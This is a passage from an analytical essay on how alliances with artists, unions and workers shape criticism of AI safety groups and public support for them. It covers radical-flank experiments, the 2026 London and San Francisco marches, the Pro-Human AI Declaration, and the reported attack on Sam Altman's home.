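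Another September essay in Dossier divides "doomers" into Bay Area effective altruists and companies such as Anthropic, and accuses both of wanting to become "permanent gatekeepers" of AI. The writer concedes that most doomers sincerely believe in the danger. Neither essay mentions artists or unions. They would be hard to include, because an illustrator's demand for payment for her drawings has no obvious connection to a plot to control the most advanced models.

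The simpler charge, that safety advocates hold the country back, came mostly from officials. In January 2026, Sacks warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race (Fortune, 2026). In September, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and promised that the United States would remain dominant in AI. According to Texas Public Radio, the administration's focus on effective altruism began with Coxon's resignation, which also had nothing to do with artists.

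The conservative writer Daniel Greenfield does mention artists and unions in *AI and the Anti-AI Movement are Threats* (2026), an essay that a reader reposted on the forum Free Republic on 1 October 2026. He describes the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference held in Washington that September, and lists among its speakers the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten, the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Steve Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders. He treats them, PauseAI US and several obscure groups as parts of one "anti-AI movement" that is short on facts and prone to panic. This is the clearest example in the record of what safety advocates fear, because the mix of speakers helps him present many separate groups as a single campaign.

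Greenfield's main accusation, though, concerns China. He alleges that the movement is using an invented emergency to bring in global government. As evidence he cites the Future of Life Institute's fellowships on US–China AI governance, a Chinese researcher's endorsement of what he calls the institute's "Human Statement", and a Rome-based coalition that wants a treaty between the two countries. If his facts are right, they show that some advocates want an agreement with China, which many of them say openly, but not that Beijing directs any of them.

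This part of his case doesn't depend on the actors or the union leader, and he doesn't discuss copyright or wages. One of the guests he names wants the reverse of what he describes. Bannon told the conference to "quarantine" AI from the Chinese Communist Party, according to Texas Public Radio, while Sanders called for a treaty. The accusation of foreign influence stems from the safety field's own demand for an international agreement, which PauseAI was making in 2024.

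### Machine-breakers or monopolists?

Critics often accuse safety advocates both of wanting to destroy AI and of wanting to monopolise it, but people who want to destroy a technology do not usually want to own all of it. Andreessen attributed the two motives to different people, with sincere Baptists providing cover for greedy bootleggers. The second *Dossier* essayist argued that the hard core of the movement would like to halt AI altogether but would settle for controlling it. Both accounts are possible, but each needs evidence that the people who want a halt are working with or for the AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who warns about extinction, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that safety advocates do not raise the alarm to help AI companies. He did see a risk that many of them are "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt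 them.

Allies affect whether a safety group is easier to portray as anti-technology or as Anthropic's lobby. A group that sides with the writers who sued Anthropic looks less like its lobby but more like an opponent of AI in general, particularly if its allies want AI-made work banned from shops and festivals. A group that avoids artists and talks only to companies and officials looks less anti-technology but more like a lobby. In September 2026, when critics were mostly attacking Amodei and his supposed cartel, looking like a lobby was more damaging.

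Defenders of AI art often accuse its opponents of protecting a privilege, because the new tools let people make pictures and films without years of training or the money to pay for it. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026), a book about AI and creative work, has an appendix on this theme, "AI, Stigma, Privilege and the Democratisation of Creative Expression". Woodbridge writes that a teenager with a mid-range graphics card can now make work whose surface quality is comparable to that of a full studio's work in 2020. He is not hostile to artists and thinks AI should serve human creativity, but a less friendly writer could use the same example to ask why professionals should be allowed to take the teenager's tools away.

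Safety advocates who backed such artists would face the same question, and critics already call them gatekeepers over who may build advanced models. The two accusations would reinforce each other, since both are about insiders withholding a useful tool from everyone else. The strength of the charge depends on the policy demanded. The creators' coalitions mainly want developers to pay for training data, which leaves the teenager free to use the resulting tool, perhaps at a higher price. A ban on training with copyrighted work, which PauseAI proposed in 2024, is much more vulnerable to the charge.

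### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home and set fire to an outer gate. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors allege that the attacker was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, who then went to OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly threatened to burn it down too. Fortune (2026) called him an "AI doomer" in its headline and reported, citing court documents, that he had written about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction".

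The San Francisco district attorney charged the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home with attempted murder, attempted arson and possession of a destructive device, among other offences (Bloomberg Government, *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman*, 2026). Federal prosecutors also charged him, and had added new charges by his first appearance in federal court (Courthouse News, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*). On 5 May he pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson (Newsday, 2026). On 8 July, with the allegations still unproven, a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, at which prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial, and new details emerged about his mental health (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

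The suspect's reported links are to the safety side of the alliance. A Substack account in his name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about extinction from superintelligence. According to Transformer, he had also posted 34 messages over about two years on PauseAI's public Discord server under the name "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to the crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack" and all violence, intimidation and harassment. Posting on a public server does not mean he acted for PauseAI, and 34 messages in two years is not many.

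The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was among the industry insiders who blamed the attack on incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". OpenAI stood to gain if the public saw its critics as dangerous, but Lehane could still be right. *Transformer*, which is sympathetic to the safety field, accepted that burning down a house might seem the lesser evil to a radicalised young man who believes superintelligence will kill everyone. A dispute over royalties would not give him that motive. *Transformer* also argued that climate campaigners have spoken for decades about a threat to human existence without provoking the violence one might expect. That comparison is a reason to think such talk leads to violence less often, but it can't show what motivated one person.

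Some of the rhetoric came from people working in the field. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down. Avoiding an alliance with artists would not have protected the Center from this.

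People close to AI condemned the attack, and the applause came from outside the field. Transformer found Reddit and Instagram users joking about the attack and asking how to contribute to a bail fund, many under their full names. The journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote a history of the Luddites, attributed the sympathy to the idea that billionaire AI executives are almost beyond democratic control. Luigi Mangione, accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024, had drawn similar admiration, so hostility to AI was probably not the only reason for the sympathy.

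A critic can therefore link AI safety to the suspect through what he read, and to the suspect's admirers through the field's allies. Lehane reportedly made only the first link. The second is more useful to critics when safety groups claim to speak for the angry public, because those groups must then explain which parts of the public they mean.

### What the dates can show

The order of the attacks, with the words that critics used or that reporters attributed to them, is as follows.

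| Date | Critic | Words | Artists or workers mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | ITIF | "neo-Luddite impulse" | Taxi drivers, as a separate nomination |
| June 2023 | Andreessen | "moral panic", "cult" | People who fear losing jobs |
| October 2023 | Andreessen | "against technology and against life" | None |
| November 2025 | Sacks | "Doomer Industrial Complex" | None |
| April 2026 | Super PACs; Lehane | "doomers" | None |
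| September 2026 | Dossier | "AI cartel", "permanent gatekeepers" | None |
| October 2026 | Greenfield | "anti-AI movement" | Actors and a union leader |

Critics were already calling safety advocates Luddites, cultists or hirelings by 2023, so the alliances did not start these attacks. The alliances may still have made the anti-technology charge more frequent or easier to believe. The examples here are prominent attacks by national figures and writers, and a search of local newspapers, talk radio or campaign advertisements might turn up many more like Greenfield's. A rise in hostile articles could also have several causes, because the alliances grew during the same months in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems and Amodei called for a slowdown.

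A proper content analysis would start from a complete collection of texts that mention safety groups, such as opinion articles, press releases, speeches in Congress and political advertisements, from several years before October 2025 to the present. At least two readers who did not know what the study was testing would record what each text accuses the groups of and whether it mentions artists, unions or a joint event. The researchers would report how often the readers agreed and what share of critical texts call a group anti-technology, rather than the raw number, which will rise whenever AI is in the news.

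The study would then need to compare groups that formed alliances with groups that did not. Suppose, with invented figures, that the share of criticism calling them anti-technology rose from 20% to 35% for groups with artist allies and from 20% to 30% for the others. The general mood would account for 10 points of the rise, and the alliances for at most the other 5. Even that estimate could be misleading, because the groups most willing to march with artists tend to be the most outspoken and might have drawn the criticism anyway.

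## Does being judged by one's allies cost support, and with whom?

Experiments come closer to measuring lost support than the dates of the attacks, which show when critics began to use a word but not whether it put anyone off. A researcher can describe the same group to every participant, change only the groups it is associated with, and compare how much support it gets. Most of this work concerns climate and animal rights campaigns, so it applies to AI only by analogy. It tests two competing predictions, which psychologists call assimilation and contrast. In assimilation, or stigma by association, people extend their dislike of one group to another associated with it. In contrast, they find the second group more reasonable by comparison.

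### Extreme neighbours

Extreme protest tactics usually reduce support for the movements that use them. In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments, with 3,399 participants in all according to the Spanish-language psychology site Psyciencia. Participants supported a movement less when its activists blocked highways or vandalised property, whether the cause was animal rights or opposition to abortion. Feinberg and colleagues concluded that people judged the acts immoral, so they felt less connected to the movement and then stopped identifying with it.

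A safety group that worries about its allies needs to know how radical allies affect support for more moderate groups. Sociologists call this change in support, up or down, the radical flank effect. According to Social Change Lab, Haines coined the term in 1984 after studying who gave money to American civil rights organisations in the 1960s. He concluded that the rise of more radical black organisations had led white groups to give more to moderate ones. Records like these leave cause and effect uncertain, since activists may also turn radical because the moderates are already winning attention.

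To separate the two, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments. In the first, 1,116 people, split equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents, read about an animal rights group. The group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or for people to stop eating animals. Its activists either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, doused meat trucks with blood and entrails, and in some cases advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, peaceful group.

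In the animal rights experiment, support for the second group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale among people who had read that the first group was violent, and 5.01 among those who had read that it was peaceful. In the second experiment, which had 1,656 participants and used two climate groups, the averages were 73.15 and 69.31 on a 100-point scale. Both gaps are about 0.14 standard deviations, so the answers of the two sets of participants overlap almost entirely. The first group's own behaviour reduced its support far more. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for it by about one point on the seven-point scale, and a radical aim lowered it by nearly two.

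One climate group's demand to end all fossil fuels within a year hardly changed how people viewed the second, peaceful group. This should reassure a safety advocate who wants licences for frontier models and worries about the aims of allied illustrators who want AI art banned from fairs. It should reassure PauseAI and Stop AI less, because the radical demand did reduce support for the group that made it. If they allied with illustrators who want payment, they would be the ones with the radical aim, since they want the world to stop training stronger models.

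A larger French experiment found that extreme protest brought no benefit to a more moderate climate group. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* covers a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, who were exposed to a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or were placed in a control group. The extreme actions lowered support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. The losses were larger for more extreme actions.

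The French result conflicts with two others on whether the damage extends to the cause. Simpson and colleagues found no loss of support for climate policy. Nylund and colleagues, who questioned 178 Australian psychology students and 511 British adults, found that disruption hurt the activists but not the wider movement, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). The French study had the largest sample of the three and included a control group, whereas Simpson and colleagues compared only violent neighbours with peaceful ones. An advocate would be unwise to count on benefiting from an ally's misbehaviour.

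Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, gave 485 people in Britain and 455 in the United States fictional newspaper articles about protests, one over university catering and one over fracking. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the British study and lowered support for the radicals in the American one. In the American study, people who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics. A safety group's own supporters may therefore be the quickest to object to an ally's conduct.

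### The motorway protests

Participants in laboratory studies read what researchers give them, so Social Change Lab looked for the effect in a real campaign. In November 2022, activists from Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, climbed the gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic for most of a week. The polling company YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

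The effect is small. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support, but awareness rose by only 0.21 points on average. That would account for about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in average support for Friends of the Earth. The UN climate conference COP27 took place in the same fortnight and may explain the rest. The survey may also have increased the contrast between the two organisations by asking about them side by side.

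On average, support for climate policies did not rise with awareness of Just Stop Oil. Greater awareness tended to go with lower support among people who felt little connection to Friends of the Earth, and with higher support among those who felt a strong one. This difference was clear in people's overall attitudes but statistically uncertain in how those attitudes changed over the two weeks. If it is real, a disruptive ally strengthens support among existing sympathisers but makes sceptics more opposed.

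Brent Simpson co-wrote the study (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues 2024, in *Nature Sustainability*), so he helped produce both of the main findings that moderates benefit. Social Change Lab also has a stake in the subject. Its funding appeal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, offers consulting to AI advocacy groups and lists the Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for disruptive protest, among its recent funders. This doesn't make the survey wrong, but it is a reason to take independent studies such as the French one seriously.

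James Ozden of the Lab has a good objection to these experiments, though. In a critique headed *Feinberg et al., 2020*, he pointed out that every participant hears about a protest, whether it is mild or extreme. Outside the laboratory, few people hear about a mild one. A disruptive protest may win less support per viewer but reach many more people.

Social Change Lab's example is Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand home insulation. The public disliked the tactics, and the group itself said direct action had failed to achieve its goals. According to Transformer, Social Change Lab nevertheless credits the protests with greatly raising the profile of insulation, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. This account is plausible, but it covers only one case, and we can't know whether those changes would have happened without the roadblocks.

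Other cases look less favourable. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* found that the group won considerable media visibility but had limited success beyond it. Rogers, Özden and colleagues reported mixed signals after Animal Rising disrupted the 2023 Grand National, Britain's biggest horse race. Attention also helps most when a cause lacks it. AI was in the news constantly by 2026, so safety advocates have less to gain from a loud ally than insulation campaigners had.

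### One group or two

Simpson and colleagues suggest that a radical group can help a moderate one if the public sees the two as separate. If opponents persuade the public that the groups are the same or closely aligned, the benefit should shrink and may turn into a loss. The researchers did not test this. Their experiments made the groups easy to tell apart, since participants read about two groups with different names, one straight after the other, and no critic claimed they were the same. With more time between the descriptions, people might have blended the two.

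Their data still show slight signs of blending. In the climate experiment, people supported the peaceful group partly because they assumed that others did too. Once the researchers controlled for that assumption, the violent group's direct effect on support for the peaceful group was negative.

AI safety meets this condition poorly in some respects. Social Change Lab itself expects the benefit mainly in large movements, such as the climate movement, where people can easily tell radicals from moderates. *AI in on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) describes a small set of AI organisations split between those that address present harms and those that put extinction first. Few outsiders would notice the split, and Leicht doubted that the public could tell policy experts from protesters. Critics also have reason to treat the groups as one, as when OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed "doomers"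 in general for the attack on Altman's home.

A safety group is easier to tell apart from an actors' union than from another AI protest group, for example one it organises a march with. Any benefit depends on the two organisations staying visibly separate, which they do when they sign a statement together but not when they share a name and programme.

Separating from allies will not help a group if people see its own members as a disagreeable type. *The Ironic Impact of Activists* (Bashir, Lockwood and colleagues, 2013) reports five studies of how people view feminists and environmentalists. Negative stereotypes made participants less willing to associate with such activists or to adopt the behaviour they recommended. The stereotype is of someone militant and eccentric, though Nadia Bashir told the University of Toronto that activists may not really be like that. The samples were modest,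 with 140 Americans recruited online in one study. A computer scientist who starts to campaign may trigger the same reaction without any artist allies, and campaigning beside a well-liked actor might even soften it.

None of the experiments described so far pairs an AI safety group with artists or a union. One that did would be cheap to run:

- Every participant reads the same description of a safety group that wants licences for frontier models.
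- One version mentions no allies, one adds an actors' union that wants consent for digital replicas, and one adds illustrators who want AI art banned from fairs.
- Half of the readers of each version also see an article that calls everyone involved a single anti-technology movement.
- A week later, the researchers ask how far participants trust the group's warning, whether it seems hostile to technology, and whether they will sign a real petition for licences.

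The sample has to be large because the likely effects are small. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.14 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level requires about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.14² = 800 people in each group, or 4,800 across six groups. The most important comparison is between readers who saw the hostile article and those who did not. If the allies reduce support for the safety group only among readers who saw the article, then opponents' publicity causes the damage, and the safety group needs to answer it rather than avoid the union.

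### Two causes in one message

Campaigners can also bundle their causes in a single platform or bill. Allies on both sides fear that the other cause will crowd out their own. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 LessWrong essay by a technology founder, Hoes and Gilardi tested one such fear, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Accounts of existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms.

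That weakens the complaint as far as public concern goes. It doesn't show whether legislators and donors, whose time and money are limited, divide them in the same way. It also doesn't address the opposite fear, that talk of present harms draws attention away from the warning about extinction.

Warnings about extinction alone are a weak way to recruit people. In March 2026, Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. On the resulting index, as given in the essay, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The essay reports no score for copyright or AI art, so the trial supports an alliance with a union more directly than one with illustrators.

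The participants read about each harm separately, so a speech on both jobs and extinction might work better or worse than one on jobs alone. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, but angry recruits are more likely to embarrass a group that depends on appearing level-headed, as the people who joked online about the attack on Altman's home did.

The issues people worry about most can differ from those that persuade them. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* (2026) reported other research by the Lab, which found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. When the Seismic Foundation surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries, job loss ranked second among their worries, after AI replacing human relationships. The essay adds that Seismic found concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years,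 even though campaigners had talked about it more. The wording of the questions may explain some of that drop.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) uses surveys from five countries to argue for campaigning on everyday concerns. It lists "Tech-Positive Urbanites" as one of the two most receptive groups. If this is right, a campaign about jobs or children can attract people who like technology, and need not support the charge that it is Luddite.

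### Who minds the label

Much of the public shares the suspicion of AI that critics mock. In a May 2026 Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their communities, according to the LessWrong essay. In an October 2025 Gallup poll, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. In Britain, Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* found that 85% favour stronger laws and only 10% have confidence in voluntary industry guidelines. It also found that people who favour regulation are more likely to vote. Among people who favour regulation, a reputation for opposing the AI industry probably loses a group little support.

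But people can want rules for AI without disliking the technology. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that 72% of the public would feel more comfortable with AI if there were laws to govern it, up from 62% in its 2023 survey. People who want to feel comfortable with AI may still be put off by a group that seems to oppose it altogether. *Persuasion with precision*, a trial of arguments on the British public by the consultancy Teneo, found opinion finely balanced, with swing voters whom either side could win. Teneo also concluded that safety had replaced jobs as the main concern. If so, safety advocates may have less need to campaign on jobs, the unions' issue, than the Social Change Lab trial suggests.

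People with technical training may be more bothered by being judged by their allies. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, joined the London march although he doubted that current models were close to catastrophic abilities. "I'm not a luddite," he told Transformer, "but I wouldn't like to promote the extinction of humanity." He still marched, but he felt the need to distance himself from the label before giving his reason.

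Engineers matter to AI safety out of proportion to their number. Donors' money has led many safety advocates into jobs at AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and government, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Transformer reported that safety-minded researchers at the companies have since won a lot of computing power for alignment work. Winning it could become harder if their colleagues came to see safety as a front for people who hate their work.

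There is little evidence that AI safety would lose engineers' support by allying with artists and workers. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of polling, notes that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it but can also worry more about particular risks. This is consistent with an engineer who dismisses complaints about AI art but takes loss of control seriously, and equally with one who puts both concerns down to ignorance. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace in September 2026, so an engineer can now want delay without seeming to side with the industry's enemies.

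The experiments provide almost no evidence about legislators and officials. Simpson and colleagues recruited online workers, and the French researchers questioned ordinary citizens. Congress has 535 members, fewer than one group in the experiment described earlier would need, and few of them would answer a questionnaire honestly. Researchers could instead question legislators' staff, or send real offices letters that differ only in the allies they mention and count the replies.

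How much legislators mind a safety group's allies matters because public support may not influence them. The LessWrong essay cites a well-known study of nearly 1,800 American policy questions over two decades, which found that organised interests and elites had an independent effect on what the government did, but the wishes of average citizens had almost none. On this evidence, a safety group would be worse off if it gained a few points of public sympathy but lost the confidence of a committee's expert staff. The essayist argues that the finding describes issues that get little public attention, and that votes count for more once an issue starts to decide elections.

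Whether such allies help or hurt a group therefore depends on what it asks for. A technical rule on testing or reporting can pass with little public notice, and the people who draft it will care whether its sponsors seem competent and fair to the industry. A pause or prohibition could never pass quietly, because it would threaten some of the largest companies in the world. Its supporters would need voters behind them, whatever officials thought of their allies.

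## What do the alliances add in reach and moral standing?

Safety groups that want a pause need far more supporters than they had on their own. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that only two people came to PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. By the summer of 2025 the group could gather a few dozen. Allies can bring more people, and they can bring moral standing, the authority people have when they speak about a harm they have suffered. One bereaved parent adds far more moral standing than a crowd of engineers, who mainly add numbers.

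### The London march

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. They wanted the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause as a first step towards binding international rules, according to PauseAI (2026). In the invitation, PauseAI called the march the first by a coalition of AI activist groups and promised testimony from people AI had already affected, followed by talks from scientists.

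Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, had started Pull the Plug only a few months earlier with Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. They want legally binding citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary people, to decide how companies develop AI.

Transformer put the crowd at about 300 at its peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a public assembly afterwards. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer's account, describes marching with "thousands", which no other account supports. Only dozens took part in the assembly, according to Real Media's *Pull the Plug*, so the count of 500 can be right only if people joined and left along the route. Even the lowest estimate is several times the previous summer's turnout.

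Three picture-book authors and illustrators came to the march together. One had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything", and told Transformer that AI was scraping her community's work, regurgitating it and replacing the people who made it. Her friend feared a time when nobody would need to make work. A musician named Andy proposed a licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses of AI. Others thought people used AI mostly for trivial things such as memes, and doubted that the benefits would ever outweigh the drawbacks. Many talked about data centres and water. Global Action Plan, which was coordinating protests against data centres around Britain that weekend, supported the march.

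Few of the marchers Transformer's reporter spoke to followed AI policy. That week the news was full of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and of OpenAI replacing it as the supplier of AI for the US military's classified systems. He expected everyone to bring this up, but the marchers he asked had not been following it. He concluded that the invitation had reached people well outside the usual audience for AI news. This is the best evidence that the alliance reached new people, although it comes from one reporter's conversations.

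It is harder to say how many of the 300 came because of the allies. *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group's account of its own work, describes the two organisations as "represented in equal numbers", which would mean about 150 people each. The marcher who estimated from sign-ups that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one would put PauseAI's share at about 75. PauseAI UK also says that attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, a group that drew just under 50 people in June 2025 would have drawn about 110 by the following February. PauseAI's turnout was therefore above its own trend if the split was equal, and below it if the marcher is right, in which case the allies supplied about three-quarters of the crowd.

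### San Francisco, and later marches

A safety group in San Francisco grew about as fast without artists or unions. About 200 people marched there on 21 March 2026 for the Stop the AI Race campaign, while earlier American protests over AI safety had drawn about 25, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Several speakers talked about chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves, but most of the marchers its reporter met feared that AI would take over and kill people. Transformer described the crowd as mostly men and nearly all white.

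The organiser, Michaël Trazzi, told Understanding AI that he wanted a demand that people inside the companies could support, rather than the largest possible anti-AI protest. He settled on asking each company to promise to pause if all the others did, and was addressing Anthropic's employees in particular. San Francisco's turnout grew eightfold, from 25 to 200, which is at least as large an increase as London's. This suggests that rising alarm about AI accounts for much of the growth in both cities. But San Francisco also has an unusual number of AI workers who might join such a march, so London's allies may still have increased its turnout.

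Trazzi marched again on 11 July. The San Francisco Chronicle counted over 200 people, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. *San Francisco*, from the German Marxist-Leninist site Rote Fahne News, gives about 350, and Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026) about 400. Technology companies in the city had recently laid off many workers, and marchers complained about jobs, rents and the environment as well as existential risk. The demand had not changed, and Rote Fahne News lists no union or artists' organisation among the allied groups. People worried about work had joined without anyone negotiating an alliance with their representatives.

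PauseAI UK made its largest gain by far in September 2026. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up within about two weeks, after stories about AI agents hacking companies and Jacob Coxon's warning that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Joseph Miller, the group's director, said that "suddenly the message clicks". That message was about extinction, not jobs or art. This fits the group's strategy of focusing on future AI. The group expects this focus to bring in members as the technology improves, so that it doesn't have to persuade them one by one.

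Signing up takes much less effort than marching, though. When PauseAI UK held its own march in London that November, hundreds of people came, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. The group had hoped for at least twice February's turnout, but "hundreds" is too vague to show whether it succeeded.

Local opposition to data centres shows how many more people the alliances could reach. In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, a community of about 8,000 where such meetings usually attract three. Over a hundred spoke against a proposed data centre, and the meeting ran past two in the morning. An organiser described goths with nose rings beside grandmothers with walkers. But Understanding AI doubts that such campaigners will stay involved in wider questions about AI once they have stopped the data centre near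 them.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Marches recruit individuals, whereas the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 recruited organisations that already had members. Its supporters wrote it in several in-person workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it, according to Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, helped to coordinate the work, as Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports. Dawn counts 34 principles, but the text of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33, under five themes:

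| Theme | Principles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | Operators can promptly shut down powerful systems |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No government bailouts for AI companies |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Companies test chatbots for effects on suicidal thinking before release |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI |
| Responsibility and accountability | 7 | Criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm |

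According to the declaration's page, 908 individuals and 313 organisations signed it. The published list repeats several organisations and includes one-person businesses, so 313 overstates the institutional support. The individuals range from a Nobel laureate in economics to a seventh-grader. More people signed the institute's earlier letters, including over 30,000 for its 2023 call for a six-month pause, partly because this time it invited only organisations and prominent individuals.

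Three large labour bodies signed: the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest federation of American unions. The Professional Audiobook Narrators Association also signed, as did individual performers and artists, including the actors Frances Fisher and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the cartoonist Wayno, and Ed Newton-Rex, whose organisation Fairly Trained certifies AI companies that license their training data. The Creators Coalition on AI and the Human Artistry Campaign, which lead the American fight over copyright, are not on the list of organisations.

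One reason may be that the declaration offers them very little. None of its 33 principles deals with copyright or payment for training data. The closest is a right to have personal data removed from training sets, which would not help an illustrator whose drawings contain no personal data. By contrast, the declaration includes safety advocates' central demand, taken almost word for word from the Statement on Superintelligence.

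The AFL-CIO Tech Institute attached its own statement, supporting "the spirit" of the principles and endorsing the five themes by name. It added demands for copyright protection, stronger collective bargaining and a say for workers in AI research. It did not mention superintelligence, so safety advocates gained its name on their demand but not its public support for the reason behind it. The institute also asked people to recognise the technology's limitations, since AI "does not supersede" the knowledge and experience that many jobs require. Someone who believes that may want safeguards at work but doubt that a machine could outperform humans at nearly everything.

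A union's signature also doesn't mean that its members have heard of the declaration. The signatory list doesn't show whether any union wrote to its members about it or asked them to act on it. The effect of the endorsements is hard to separate from that of the Future of Life Institute's advertising, on which it planned to spend up to $8 million in five states, starting the month before. The survey in Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) found large majorities for the principles, but it can't show that a union's support persuaded anybody, because voters answered it in February, before the declaration was published, and weren't told who supported the principles.

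### Who has the standing to warn

The main argument about moral standing comes from Alex McCoy, who leads work with the left at the advocacy group Humans First. Community organisers on the left have a rule, "center the most impacted", and McCoy told Transformer that the reason for it is practical, because those people "are going to fight the hardest". He expects Congress to legislate on AI in any case, and thinks the organised groups that show up will shape the result. Safety advocates cannot match the industry's money, so in his view they need allies with power of their own.

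Few people in AI safety have been harmed by AI themselves. Transformer's examples of those who have are first-generation graduates who cannot find work, women humiliated by deepfakes, and content moderators in Nairobi who look at traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and runs a training programme for people who make videos about AI safety, objects to a small group of similar people deciding for everyone, and asked how they know how he feels.

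Safety researchers have noticed that outsiders may distrust them. In a survey of 17 prominent figures in the field, two of the most common complaints were that the field was too theoretical and too insular. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, said that outsiders struggle to judge how far to trust people's stated motives when their actions look the same as deliberate power-seeking. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, imagined how it would look if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. An illustrator who has lost commissions to AI does not face that suspicion, but she has a financial interest, and an unsympathetic listener may see her complaint as a dispute over pay.

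The best-known allies do not necessarily have the strongest moral claim. Film actors have a union, lawyers and access to reporters, which the moderators in Nairobi mostly lack. Among the declaration's signatories, Megan Garcia probably has more moral authority than any actor, because her 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Her experience bears directly on several of the declaration's principles, such as testing chatbots before release and protecting children from emotional manipulation.

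Artists' moral standing bears less directly on superintelligence. An illustrator can speak with authority about what a company did to her. If it took her drawings without asking, that is evidence that the company puts its own interests first and needs outside rules, which is one premise of the case for regulating advanced AI. The host of the London march reasoned similarly outside Meta when she asked the crowd whether they trusted technology companies with their jobs, data and children, and they shouted "no". But an illustrator has no special knowledge of whether a future system would escape human control. Listeners still have to rely on researchers for that, which is perhaps why PauseAI's invitation promised testimony and scientific talks as separate parts of the day.

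McCoy would say this separates things that belong together. He calls job losses, surveillance and data centres "symptoms", and says the disease is a set of unaccountable billionaires trying to concentrate power. Many safety advocates would agree that the companies need to answer to someone, but their deepest fear does not depend on who owns the companies. A public laboratory with honest managers could also lose control of a system it did not understand. If campaigners teach people that the problem is greedy owners, some may accept a change of owner as the solution.

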